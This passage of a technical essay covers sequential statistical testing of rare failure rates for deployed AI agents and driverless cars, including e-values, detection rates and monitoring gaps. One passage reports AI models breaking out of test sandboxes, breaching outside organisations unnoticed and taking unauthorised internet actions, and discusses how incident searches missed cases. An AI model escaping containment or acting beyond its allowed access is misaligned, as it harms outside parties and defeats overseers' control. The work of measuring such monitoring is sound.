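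As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether each company's report mentioned police involvement. It did for 68% of the yes group, 42% of the maybe group and 16% of the no group. They take this as a sign of consistent coding, which seems fair. They also suggest that the police may have heard about fewer crashes than the study counted, but the percentages imply that the police heard about more. The no group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, compared with the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's figure in proportion would leave its rate about 64% below the human one, so the main conclusion still holds.

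Data on human drivers' failures are incomplete too, because over half of US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) mentions fear of higher insurance premiums as one reason. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking what a reasonable person would report, instead of what the law requires. If real drivers report less than that, the comparison is biased against Waymo. In its own injury comparison, Waymo instead adjusts the human rate for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, which raises the rate by nearly half.

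The severity of a crash also depends on how many people are in the vehicles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but 31 of its 64 vehicles had nobody aboard, so there were fewer people to hurt. That is a real benefit to the public, but it isn't evidence of how well the cars drive.

The researchers consider their method unsustainable because people cannot keep reading every description as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, standard codes for damage, and a marker for the main record of each crash. Until companies publish mileage, the 50 Cruise crashes that the researchers also judged reportable, or possibly reportable, cannot be converted into a crash rate.

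### The arithmetic of missed failures

Let q be the detection rate, the share of failures that reach the log. If the true failure rate is p, recorded failures occur at a rate of q × p. By the rule of three, n tasks with no recorded failure bound that product at 3/n, so the bound on the true rate is

p ≤ 3/(q × n)

With q = 0.2, the AI company needs 150,000 clean tasks to support its limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes five months of service instead of one. If it ignores the missed failures and stops at 30,000 tasks, the supporting test loses its guarantee. At a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean log is then 55% instead of 5%.

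Missed failures can prevent the alarm test from raising a real alarm, though they cannot cause a false one. If the agent fails at three times its limit, an operator who finds every failure has a 79% chance of seeing the seven failures the test needs within 30 days. That chance falls to 17% with q = 0.5 and to 0.3% with q = 0.2.

A fall in the detection rate looks like an improvement in safety. If the company replaces its complaints phone line with a web form and hears about 40% of failures instead of 80%, the recorded failure rate halves even though the agent fails as often as before, and managers may credit the latest model update. The operator should therefore log changes to the monitoring as carefully as changes to the agent, and estimate q again after each one.

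Once the operator has a range for q, it can correct both tests by multiplying the limit by q and comparing the recorded rate with that adjusted limit. The supporting test should use the lowest plausible q and the alarm test the highest, which is 1 if no lower upper bound is known. Events that staff wrongly record as failures raise the recorded rate and can set off the alarm, so someone should confirm each recorded failure.

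### Estimating the detection rate

The most direct way to measure the monitor's detection rate is to plant known failures and count how many it finds. Suppose staff insert 50 fake bad transactions into the log and the monitor catches 40. The estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 66%, at 97.5% confidence. If the operator uses 66% and runs the supporting test at a 2.5% error rate, the overall error rate stays within 5%, and the number of clean tasks required rises from 30,000 to about 56,000.

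This assumes that planted failures are as hard to find as real ones. Planted ones are often easier to find, because staff can plant only the failures they have thought of. Planting records in a log also does not measure how often customers complain.

Random audits avoid that bias because reviewers check ordinary tasks whether or not anything flagged them, but they require many tasks. If reviewers check 2,000 random tasks and find no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is fifteen times the company's limit. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would produce only 0.2 failures on average in such a sample, so the audit would usually find no failures from which to estimate q.

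Checking mainly suspicious tasks finds more failures but leaves the same gap. Suppose reviewers check the 300 most suspicious of a month's 30,000 tasks and find three serious failures, then check 2,000 of the other 29,700 at random and find none. At 95% confidence, the unchecked tasks could still contain up to about 43 failures, so the company's detection rate could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. The audit also works only if reviewers recognise a failure when they see one.

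A third method compares two detectors, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and catching again. Suppose an automated monitor finds 30 failures, customer complaints reveal 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 that customers reported, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all failures, there must have been

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different failures, so about 12 escaped both.

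The calculation assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. Usually both detectors catch the same obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were another 50 failures that neither the monitor nor a customer could see, the lists would not change, but the true total would be 100. Detectors that specialise in different failures make the estimate too high, which is the safer error in a supporting test. The method also needs plenty of failures. An agent at the company's limit would take 500,000 tasks to produce 50 serious ones, so in practice the operator would estimate q on minor failures and have to argue that serious ones are no harder to find.

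### Records that leave out the type of failure

Even a complete count of failures can mislead if the log does not record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference to work out the effect in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. In their example, a monitor in an automated vehicle either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser bound.

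Whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure matters only after a failure occurs. Suppose a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the log records only that a failure happened, the assessor needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to get back to 95%. If it also records the type, the assessor needs about ten trillion. The second figure relies on evidence that neither type can be rarer than 1 in a million billion. Without such a lower bound for each type, no amount of failure-free operation is enough to get back to 95%.

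The assessor needs more evidence when the log records the type of failure, odd as that seems. Suppose the monitor allowed something dangerous. The assessor could believe that a good monitor almost never makes that mistake, and that its rare failures are all needless interventions. Under that belief, the failure that occurred would be nearly impossible for a good monitor, so it counts heavily against this one. When the log omits the type, the calculation treats the failure as an ordinary one and leaves out this worst case.

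The assessor with the less detailed log is therefore overconfident despite using a cautious method, because the method cannot account for failure types that were not recorded. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every mix of types that could have produced the total, and reporting the lowest confidence. An easier remedy for the AI company is to record from the first day whether each failure was a wrong payment, a damaged record or a data leak.

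To decide the type, an analyst sometimes has to work out what would have happened without the intervention. For example, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. The AI company faces the same task whenever a member of staff blocks one of the agent's actions.

### Finding failures in AI services

Customers report some kinds of failure more reliably than others. Someone whose refund is $600 short will probably complain, but someone who receives $600 too much may not. A customer who gets confident but wrong advice may never discover that it was wrong.

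Reports also arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the "blind period" between a decision and the discovery of whether it was right. This period lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine. The delay lowers the detection rate most for recent tasks. If complaints about the AI agent arrive after an exponentially distributed delay averaging 20 days, then on day 30 the company has heard about only 48% of the failures that customers will eventually report. Its 30,000 tasks therefore provide only as much evidence as about 14,500 tasks with no reporting delay. The operator can weight each task by the chance that a failure would have been reported by now, or leave recent tasks out of the count.

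Many operators fill the gap by watching for changes in the inputs, which they can measure immediately. Solozobov tested a combination of these signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that altered the inputs but missed those that changed the right answer while the inputs looked the same. No method that uses only inputs could have detected the missed changes. Fraudsters try to create this kind of change by imitating ordinary purchases.

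Automated graders, usually other language models, can check every task immediately. Their accuracy is a poor guide to their detection rate, because nearly all tasks are sound. If failures occurred at the AI company's limit, a grader that approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time but find no failures. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of sound tasks would raise about 300 false alarms in a month containing three real failures. Staff can review the flagged tasks, but a failure that the grader passes will probably go unnoticed, especially if the grader and the agent share a model and make the same mistakes.

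Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, warn that even fairly accurate labels from language models can be badly biased and can make confidence intervals invalid. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they need at least some tasks with known correct answers. Cho and colleagues address cases where there are none, such as an agent that changes a website to increase use of the site. They replace each missing label with a pair of e-values, which measure the evidence for and against the change having worked, and use these to calculate limits on how many of the agent's decisions were right. This method suits outcomes that an operator can measure repeatedly. An operator can't do that for a single mistaken refund, so the AI company still needs people to check a sample.

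Operators can also overlook serious failures in their own logs for months. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own past tests. The search found the three incidents mentioned earlier, the first of which dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

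In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its automated search had missed. It widened the search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no others, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The original search had found three of the four known incidents, and a smaller share of the total if others remain undiscovered. Few AI companies have published even that much about how well their monitoring works, but four cases are too few for a useful estimate, since the detection rate could be as low as 25%, at 95% confidence. The wider search is reassuring only if it was better than the first at detecting incidents, and only for runs in which a model could have reached an outside system.

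The total also depends on how a failure is defined. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its own tests of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas the July incidents resulted from a misconfiguration. The total is four if only accidental connections that led to intrusions count, and five if all unauthorised actions on outside systems do. All five happened in tests with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so neither total gives a failure rate for Claude in ordinary use.

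## Building a test that stays valid however often it is checked

An operator who checks the record every morning needs a measure of evidence whose error rate holds whenever they stop checking. Statisticians build such measures from a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on the outcome of each task, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis being tested were true. Nobody can expect to profit from fair odds, however they choose when to stop. If the $1 grows to $20 anyway, the hypothesis is probably wrong, and the gambler's total measures the evidence against it.

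Ville worked out the mathematics in 1939. Robbins and others later developed tests from it, but few statisticians worked on these tests until about 2017 (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

### E-values and Ville's inequality

The payoff from a single $1 bet is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If the gambler bets the whole capital again on every task, the payoffs multiply, and the running capital is a test martingale. When the hypothesis is true, the expected capital after the next task equals the current capital, whatever has happened so far.

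An e-process is any running measure that is an e-value no matter when monitoring stops. Analysts need this wider term because a hypothesis often covers many failure rates, and odds that are fair at one rate may favour the gambler at another. They can imagine a separate game against each rate and report the smallest capital among these games.

Ville's inequality converts capital into an error rate. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. To prove this, choose any number of tasks n, and let the gambler stop when the capital reaches 20, or after n tasks if that comes first. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected final capital is at most 1. The gambler finishes with at least 20 whenever the capital got that far, and with at least 0 otherwise. Therefore

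1 ≥ expected final capital ≥ 20 × P(capital reaches 20 within n tasks)

and the probability is at most 5%. This is true for every n, so it is also true for a record that never ends. An operator who rejects the hypothesis when the capital first reaches 20 will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, even after checking every task for years. For a 1% error rate, the threshold is 100.

### The supporting test for the AI service

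The supporting test bets against the hypothesis that the agent has at least 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks. Call that limit p0, and suppose the gambler bets on a rate of p1 = 1 in 50,000. After each task, the operator multiplies the capital by the probability of the outcome under p1 divided by its probability under p0:

- for a task without a serious failure, (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) ≈ 1.00008
- for a serious failure, p1/p0 = 0.2

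If the true rate is exactly p0, the expected multiplier is

(1 − p0) × (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) + p0 × p1/p0 = (1 − p1) + p1 = 1

so the game is fair. At any higher failure rate the gambler does worse, because failures reduce the capital more often. One game therefore covers every rate that the hypothesis allows.

Each clean task increases the capital by 0.008%, compounded. With no failures, the capital reaches 20 after about 37,400 tasks (ln 20 ÷ 0.00008). A failure divides the capital by five, and recovering from that takes about 20,100 more clean tasks. An agent that fails once can therefore still pass after about 57,600 tasks in total.

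The ordinary test needs only 30,000 clean tasks, and so does the boldest possible bet, p1 = 0. This bet multiplies the capital by 1/0.9999 after each clean task, but a single failure reduces the capital to zero, and it can never recover. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. Even an agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of its limit, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tasks.

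If the operator begins a new count with a fresh $1 after each such failure, one of the counts will eventually reach $20, even for an agent exactly at its limit. With a restart at every failure, that agent would pass after about 190,000 tasks on average.

The boldest bet accepts the shortest clean record that any test with a 5% error rate can accept, because an agent at the limit has more than a 5% chance of producing a shorter one. A bet that can survive a failure therefore needs about 7,500 more clean tasks than the boldest bet, or roughly another week of service.

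### Spreading the bet

Betting on the wrong rate can delay the decision, but it never raises the error rate above 5%. Polson and colleagues show that the average time to a decision is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth in the logarithm of the capital per task. For an agent whose true rate is 1 in 50,000, the average is about 62,700 tasks.

Betting on a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 tends to gain capital only if the true rate is below about 1 in 20,100. An agent that fails once in 15,000 tasks meets its limit, but its failures shrink the capital faster than its clean tasks rebuild it, so it has only about a 32% chance of ever passing.

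To protect against a bad guess, the operator can split the starting dollar between several bets and add up their capitals. Such a mixture is still an e-process if the operator fixes the shares beforehand. The table gives the first morning on which the AI service could pass, with the mixture divided equally between rates of zero, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 20,000:

| Serious failures so far | Ordinary 5% test | Bet on 1 in 50,000 | Mixture of three bets |
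|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Day 30 | Day 38 | Day 36 |
| 1 | Day 48 | Day 58 | Day 68 |
| 2 | Day 63 | Day 78 | Day 87 |
| 4 | Day 92 | Day 118 | Day 124 |
| 10 | Day 170 | Day 239 | Day 220 |

The day counts for the ordinary test are valid only if the operator planned to check only once, while those for the two betting tests are valid however often the operator checks.

The first failure wipes out the boldest third of the mixture, so the single bet is faster with one to five failures. From the sixth failure on, the mixture is faster, because the share on 1 in 20,000 loses only half its value with each failure. Spreading the dollar over every rate below the limit would let any agent that meets its limit pass eventually, but an agent only slightly better than the limit could take years.

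Many anytime-valid tests have a lower error rate than they permit. In simulations by Patra and Jha, an e-value procedure with a 5% allowance produced 2.2% false positives. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), a deliberately cautious procedure produced none in 10,000 simulations. One reason for the gap is that capital often jumps well past the threshold. In the supporting test, capital rises in tiny steps, so a borderline agent's chance of ever passing with the single bet is almost exactly 5%.

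### Hours, miles and missed failures

For a system measured in hours or miles, N failures in an exposure of T give a capital of

(r1/r0)^N × exp((r0 − r1) × T)

where r0 is the limit and r1 is the rate the gambler bets on. Take the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit for driverless cars, and bet on a fifth of it. The cars would need 344 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million for a single planned test, and each death would add 185 million. The company could check the total after every mile.

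If the log misses some failures, the operator has to test the recorded rate against a lower limit. If it records only half of them, the limit becomes 1 recorded failure in 20,000 tasks. If the operator also halved the rate in the bet, the test would require twice as many tasks without a recorded failure, about 75,000.

### Confidence sequences

The operator can use the same method to find which failure rates are ruled out by the record. This takes a separate test against every possible limit, betting that the true rate is a fifth of that limit. The operator rules out a limit once its test's capital reaches 20, and the highest remaining limit is the upper bound. The bounds from successive days form a confidence sequence, with at least a 95% chance that all of them are above the true rate.

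For rare failures, the bound that n tasks with k failures would give is approximately

(3.74 + 2.01 × k)/n

With no failures, the bound is 3.74/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. After 100,000 tasks with one failure, it is 0.58 per 10,000, while an ordinary 95% bound would be 0.47. The bound is higher, but the company can show it on a dashboard and let anyone act on it on any day. The company can also keep the lowest bound reached so far, as long as the true failure rate has not changed.

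### Wald's test and driver assistance

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses the same capital but adds a lower threshold at which the operator gives up. Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that removing this threshold turns Wald's test into the betting test.

Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of passing a borderline agent and a 20% chance of giving up on one that fails once in 50,000 tasks. Wald's formulas give an upper threshold of 0.8/0.05 = 16 and a lower one of 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. An agent with no failures then passes after 34,700 tasks instead of 37,400, but two failures in the first 20,800 tasks end the test. If the operator resumes it later, the guarantee no longer holds. The formulas are also approximate. Because a failure can push the capital far below the lower threshold, the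 true chance of passing a borderline agent is above 5%, though at most 6.25%.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Wald's test could reduce the test driving that driver-assistance systems need under ISO 21448. This standard covers hazards that can arise without a vehicle malfunction, such as automatic emergency braking for an obstacle that isn't there. Its example uses the calculation behind the rule of three to set a distance that the system must cover without such an event. If an event occurs, the system fails, and the company cannot drive further to try to pass, because that would raise the error rate.

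Betschinske and colleagues calculated that, at a 1% error rate, Wald's test would shorten the minimum distance only if it would fail a good enough system more than about 92% of the time. Even this saving is an artefact of Wald's approximate formulas, because a system exactly at the limit has more than a 1% chance of covering any shorter distance without an event. The researchers conclude that the test's main benefit is that it can continue after an event, which agrees with the figures for the AI service.

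They also found a mistake in an earlier proposal to use Wald's test. The proposal compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one, when both rates should have been at or below the limit. This mistake reduced the required driving, but also meant the test no longer limited the chance of passing an unacceptable system.

### Planned looks

Pocock's method of planned looks is a group-sequential design, a type common in clinical trials. For example, the AI company could plan to look on days 41 and 82, and pass the agent if it has no failures at the first look or at most three at the second. The chance of passing a borderline agent is 4.7%. With the bet on 1 in 50,000, an agent with three failures could not pass until day 98, so the planned design saves more than two weeks. However, the operator cannot pass the agent between the two looks, and an agent with four or more failures by day 82 can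 no longer pass under the plan.

Brannath and Fischer proved that adaptive trial designs are formally equivalent to tests built from e-values. Trial designers usually try to use the full 5% significance level, while developers of e-values give up some of it to keep the option of continuing the test.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from a planned test with a fixed sample size. Each time they check the data, they calculate the chance that this test would eventually reject the hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis holds for the data still to come. They stop once that chance is high enough. They report nearly the best possible power, but the operator must still choose a final sample size.

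### Bayes factors and posterior confidence

When a hypothesis specifies one exact failure rate, a Bayes factor can equal the capital from a mixture of bets. The supporting test's hypothesis includes every rate at or above the limit. Polson and colleagues warn that a Bayes factor is then an e-value only for the average of those rates under the analyst's prior.

The difference can be large. Suppose an analyst compares rates spread evenly below 1 in 10,000 with rates spread evenly between 1 in 10,000 and 1. Nearly all the rates in the second group are implausibly high, such as 30% or 70%, and a handful of clean tasks rules them out. The Bayes factor reaches 20 after 19 clean tasks, but an agent exactly at its limit would complete them without a serious failure 99.8% of the time.

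A posterior probability has a similar weakness. If the analyst starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the probability that the claim is true rises above 95% on the same days that the ordinary test in the table passes, so checking it daily would pass borderline services just as often. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on failure rates near zero and would pass the agent after 19,200 clean tasks. Betschinske and colleagues reject using this prior to justify less testing, and recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is an accepted way to include earlier evidence.

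Statisticians disagree about whether stopping early is a problem for Bayesian analysis. A posterior probability remains a coherent degree of belief whenever the analyst stops, but it limits the rate of false passes only on average over the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the prior easier to defend but does not remove this limitation. A regulator who wants at most 5% of borderline systems to pass, regardless of the prior, needs an e-process or a design with planned interim analyses.

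### What to fix in advance

Before the first task, the operator has to fix the limit, the definition of a failure, the unit of exposure and the opening bet, including how to divide the dollar. The operator can decide later when to check, when to stop and whether to continue after a bad month. The operator can even change the bet, as long as the new one applies only to tasks whose outcomes nobody has seen. After 20,000 clean tasks, for example, the operator could start betting on 1 in 100,000. If the count ends with a capital of 12, the company can report the 12 and later multiply it by the results of further service.

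Ramdas and colleagues warn that e-values can still be abused. An analyst could calculate the capital from many bets and report only the largest, a practice they call "e-hacking". Recording the opening bet with an outside assessor would make this harder.

Late reports cause a similar problem without anyone intending it. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that sequential methods usually assume that data from earlier tests will not change. Suppose the AI service passes on day 38, and on day 50 a customer reports a serious failure from day 35. Counting that failure lowers the capital on day 38 to about 4. The earlier remedy for late reports, leaving recent tasks out of the count, avoids this.

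### Vaccine safety

Public-health researchers have used sequential tests to monitor vaccines since 2005, according to Leite (2018), who found 31 such systems, mostly in the United States. These are alarm tests of the hypothesis that the vaccine adds no risk. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* says that researchers at the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which pools health records, first chose Wald's test so they could check the data every week.

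Wald's test requires the analyst to specify the size of the extra risk in advance. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues removed that requirement with the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). At each look, it uses whichever increased risk fits the data best. In gambling terms, the analyst chooses the bet after seeing the outcome, so Ville's inequality no longer justifies a threshold of 20. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* that analysts instead calculate a threshold before monitoring begins, from the number of looks and the number of cases expected by each look. Leite found that 44% of systems used the version of MaxSPRT that compares a count with an expected rate, and another 24% used a version that compares two groups.

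*Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*, an early study, applied MaxSPRT to weekly data from eight health plans on a new meningococcal vaccine. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* ran the test monthly.

Measuring a risk takes further work, such as the regression and chart checks that Datalink researchers used to study a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. MDedge reported that they compared 83,107 children who had the combined vaccine with 376,354 who had separate injections, and found more fevers and seizures seven to ten days after the combined one. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* reports an excess of 4.3 fever-related seizures per 10,000 doses (95% interval 2.6 to 5.6).

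Vaccine researchers also learned that checking the data repeatedly may not be the largest source of error. When the Datalink team tested its methods on old data, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had shown. Recorded seizure rates had changed over the years, probably because clinics had become better at collecting data.

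Schuemie and colleagues measured this kind of bias with 93 conditions that a flu vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. Correcting for the bias made more difference than correcting for repeated looks. An e-process does not protect against this bias either, so an AI company that improves its test but ignores its detection rate may have fixed the smaller problem.

### Software releases

Netflix uses sequential tests when it tries a new version of its software on a small, randomly chosen group of users before releasing it to everyone. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, say that its developers had been running ordinary tests repeatedly to catch faults early, which produced too many false alarms. The new method puts confidence sequences around the whole distribution of a measurement, because a fault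 can make the slowest starts much slower without changing the average.

In one case, the new version increased the delay between pressing play and the video starting. The test detected this at the 1% level after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues also let a test end without an alarm once the confidence sequence shows that any difference is too small to matter.

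Robotics researchers have made similar savings before release. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) compared robot control programs using up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests needed.

Netflix gets its answers in seconds because viewers start videos constantly. Serious failures of an AI agent are so rare that even a valid test takes weeks, during which customers and their requests may change. Netflix has the same difficulty with rarely used devices. Lindon and colleagues' method for counting events assumes that the typical gap between events stays the same, and they warn that changes in viewing habits are likely to break this assumption during a long test. They expect some protection because any such change affects the old and new versions equally. The AI company lacks this protection because it compares its agent with a fixed limit rather than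 a second group.

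## What the test shows when the deployment keeps changing

The calculations so far assumed that the AI agent had one failure rate throughout its record. In deployment, a serious failure is more likely for a refund than for a question about opening hours, and the likelihood changes as customers, staff and the agent's stored notes change. Even when the evidence (the capital from the supporting test) reaches 20, the operator still has to work out which failure rate it applies to.

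### Three possible conclusions

Let p_i be the chance that task i ends in a serious failure, given everything that happened before it. When p_i varies, a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 could have three meanings:

- p_i was below the limit at some time.
- The average of p_i over all tasks so far is below the limit.
- p_i is below the limit now.

Customers care most about the present rate, but past outcomes cannot establish it without an assumption about how quickly the rate can change. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that a test of the supporting kind gives assurance about the future only if conditions stay the same.

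Knowing that the rate was below the limit at some time is of very little use. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster who does much worse than a rival six days a week and slightly better on Sundays. A powerful test will reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, and a careless reader will then choose the worse forecaster.

The average so far is more useful, and the supporting test can establish it if the bet stays the same throughout.

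### Why a constant bet supports the average

Each task multiplies the capital by 1 + s × (p0 − x), where p0 is the limit and x is 1 for a serious failure and 0 otherwise. The stake, s, is roughly the share of the capital that a failure destroys. For the bet on 1 in 50,000, s is 0.8, which gives the earlier multipliers of 1.00008 and 0.2.

Given the past, the expected multiplier for task i is 1 + s × (p0 − p_i). Let A be the product of these expected multipliers over all tasks so far. Nobody can calculate A without knowing the p_i, but dividing the capital by A turns the game into a fair one. By Ville's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that capital ÷ A never reaches 20. If it never does, A is above 1 whenever the capital is 20 or more.

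The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Over n tasks with average failure probability p̄, this means

(1/n) × ln A ≤ ln(1 + s × (p0 − p̄))

If A is above 1, the left side is positive, so the right side is too, and p̄ must be below p0. Therefore, with 95% probability, the average failure probability so far is below the limit at every moment when the evidence is 20 or more.

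The proof does not assume that tasks are independent or that the rate follows any pattern. Ramdas and colleagues give a similar result for continuous measurements, where an interval built for a fixed mean also covers the running mean. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives an approximate version for large samples.

The guarantee applies only while the evidence is at 20 or more. If the evidence reached 20 in June and has since fallen to 3, the company can still say that its average failure rate was below the limit in June. It should publish its latest upper bound on the failure rate rather than the lowest one it has reached, which describes an earlier average.

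### What goes wrong when the bet changes

Changing the bet between tasks keeps the game fair, but it can weaken the conclusion. Suppose the AI agent fails twice in 10,000 tasks on weekdays and once in 100,000 at weekends, when requests are simpler. Its average failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000, well above the limit. An operator who bets on a rate of 1 in 50,000 at weekends and stakes nothing on weekdays will reach 20 after about 23 weeks on average. This result correctly shows that the failure rate was sometimes below the limit, even though the average rate is still above it.

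Few operators would do this deliberately, but one who stakes more after clean stretches and less after failures could produce a similar effect if good and bad periods alternate. When bets change, the evidence is about an average that weights each task by its stake. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents in games, centres one of its intervals on such an average and states the exact guarantee for a constant mean. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) avoid a betting method for changing data because it requires all observations to share a mean, and instead use a bound that allows the mean to vary.

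Small changes of stake do little damage. Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, evidence of 20 still shows that the average is below

p0 × (largest stake ÷ smallest stake)

Betting on a rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 50,000 raises the stake from 0.8 to 0.9. The company could then claim an average rate below 1.125 in 10,000.

A mixture of constant bets, such as the three-way split described earlier, keeps the full guarantee. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) classifies such mixtures as a special kind of changing bet, because their overall stake shifts as some parts win and others lose. But the proof applies to each part separately, and therefore to their sum.

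### A good history can hide a bad month

Even a correct statement about the average can mislead. Suppose the agent completes 500,000 tasks with 5 serious failures, a tenth of its limit. The evidence from the bet on 1 in 50,000 is then about 8 × 10^13. Something changes, and the next 10,000 tasks bring 5 more failures, which is five times the limit. The calculation is

1.00008^509,990 × 0.2^10 ≈ 5 × 10^10

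The evidence is still billions of times higher than the threshold. The arithmetic is correct, since 10 failures in 510,000 tasks is about a fifth of the limit. But a manager who takes the figure to describe today's service will be badly wrong.

If failures continue at the new rate, the evidence drops below 20 only after another 30,000 tasks and 15 more failures. Even then, the observed average is less than half the limit. The average would reach the limit about 112 days after the change. Timans and colleagues describe the same effect in alarm tests, which detect later changes more slowly because new evidence must first outweigh the earlier favourable evidence. An operator therefore needs a separate alarm designed to detect change.

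Reporting the highest value the evidence has reached would make matters worse, because that maximum is not an e-value. Ville's inequality covers the maximum, so it is legitimate to reject the hypothesis when the evidence first reaches 20. But for an agent exactly at its limit, the expected capital stays at 1 while the expected maximum can grow without bound, as *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) notes. Multiplying the maximum by later results would therefore overstate the evidence.

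Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2010), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, worked out which corrections remove the exaggeration. One is to take half the square root of the maximum, so a peak of 1,600 counts as 20. An operator could put half the opening dollar into the ordinary test and half into the corrected maximum, which protects some of the evidence against later losses. An agent with no failures would then take longer to pass, about 45,100 tasks instead of 37,400.

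The corrected maximum never falls, so a researcher using it will never regret collecting more data, according to *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025). This property suits a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a drug works, but not a service that can deteriorate, because a fall in the evidence may be the only visible sign of trouble.

### Windows and discounting

The operator could instead calculate the evidence from only the last 50,000 tasks. In the example above, the five recent failures would bring it below 0.02. But with a window this short, the evidence can reach 20 only if there are no failures, because it is about 55 with none and 11 with one. An agent that fails on average once in 50,000 tasks, a fifth of its limit, would have a window without failures only 37% of the time.

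False passes also accumulate. An agent exactly at its limit has less than a 1% chance of a clean window on any given day, but roughly a 20% chance of at least one in a year. Timans and colleagues found a similar trade-off in alarm tests, where a sliding window reacts faster but makes false alarms more likely.

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old tasks. For example, the operator could raise the capital to the power 0.98 every morning before adding the day's results. With a clean record, the capital would then level off at about 55 instead of growing forever, so one failure would bring it below 20. The agent would need 69 clean days to pass instead of 38. Discounted capital is still an e-value on a date fixed in advance, because taking this power cannot raise its expected value above 1. But the guarantee no longer holds if the operator checks every day and acts on the best result.

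### Adaptation that does no harm

The test also remains valid when a company expands its service after good months and pauses it after bad ones, because the test allows stopping or continuing after seeing the results. Ramdas and Wang use the term "optional continuation" for the freedom to collect more data because earlier results looked promising.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials. A promising first trial attracts more trials and a disappointing one may end the research, so the results influence which evidence exists. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019) showed that this biases ordinary analyses even when no researcher acts improperly, and that tests based on likelihood ratios withstand it.

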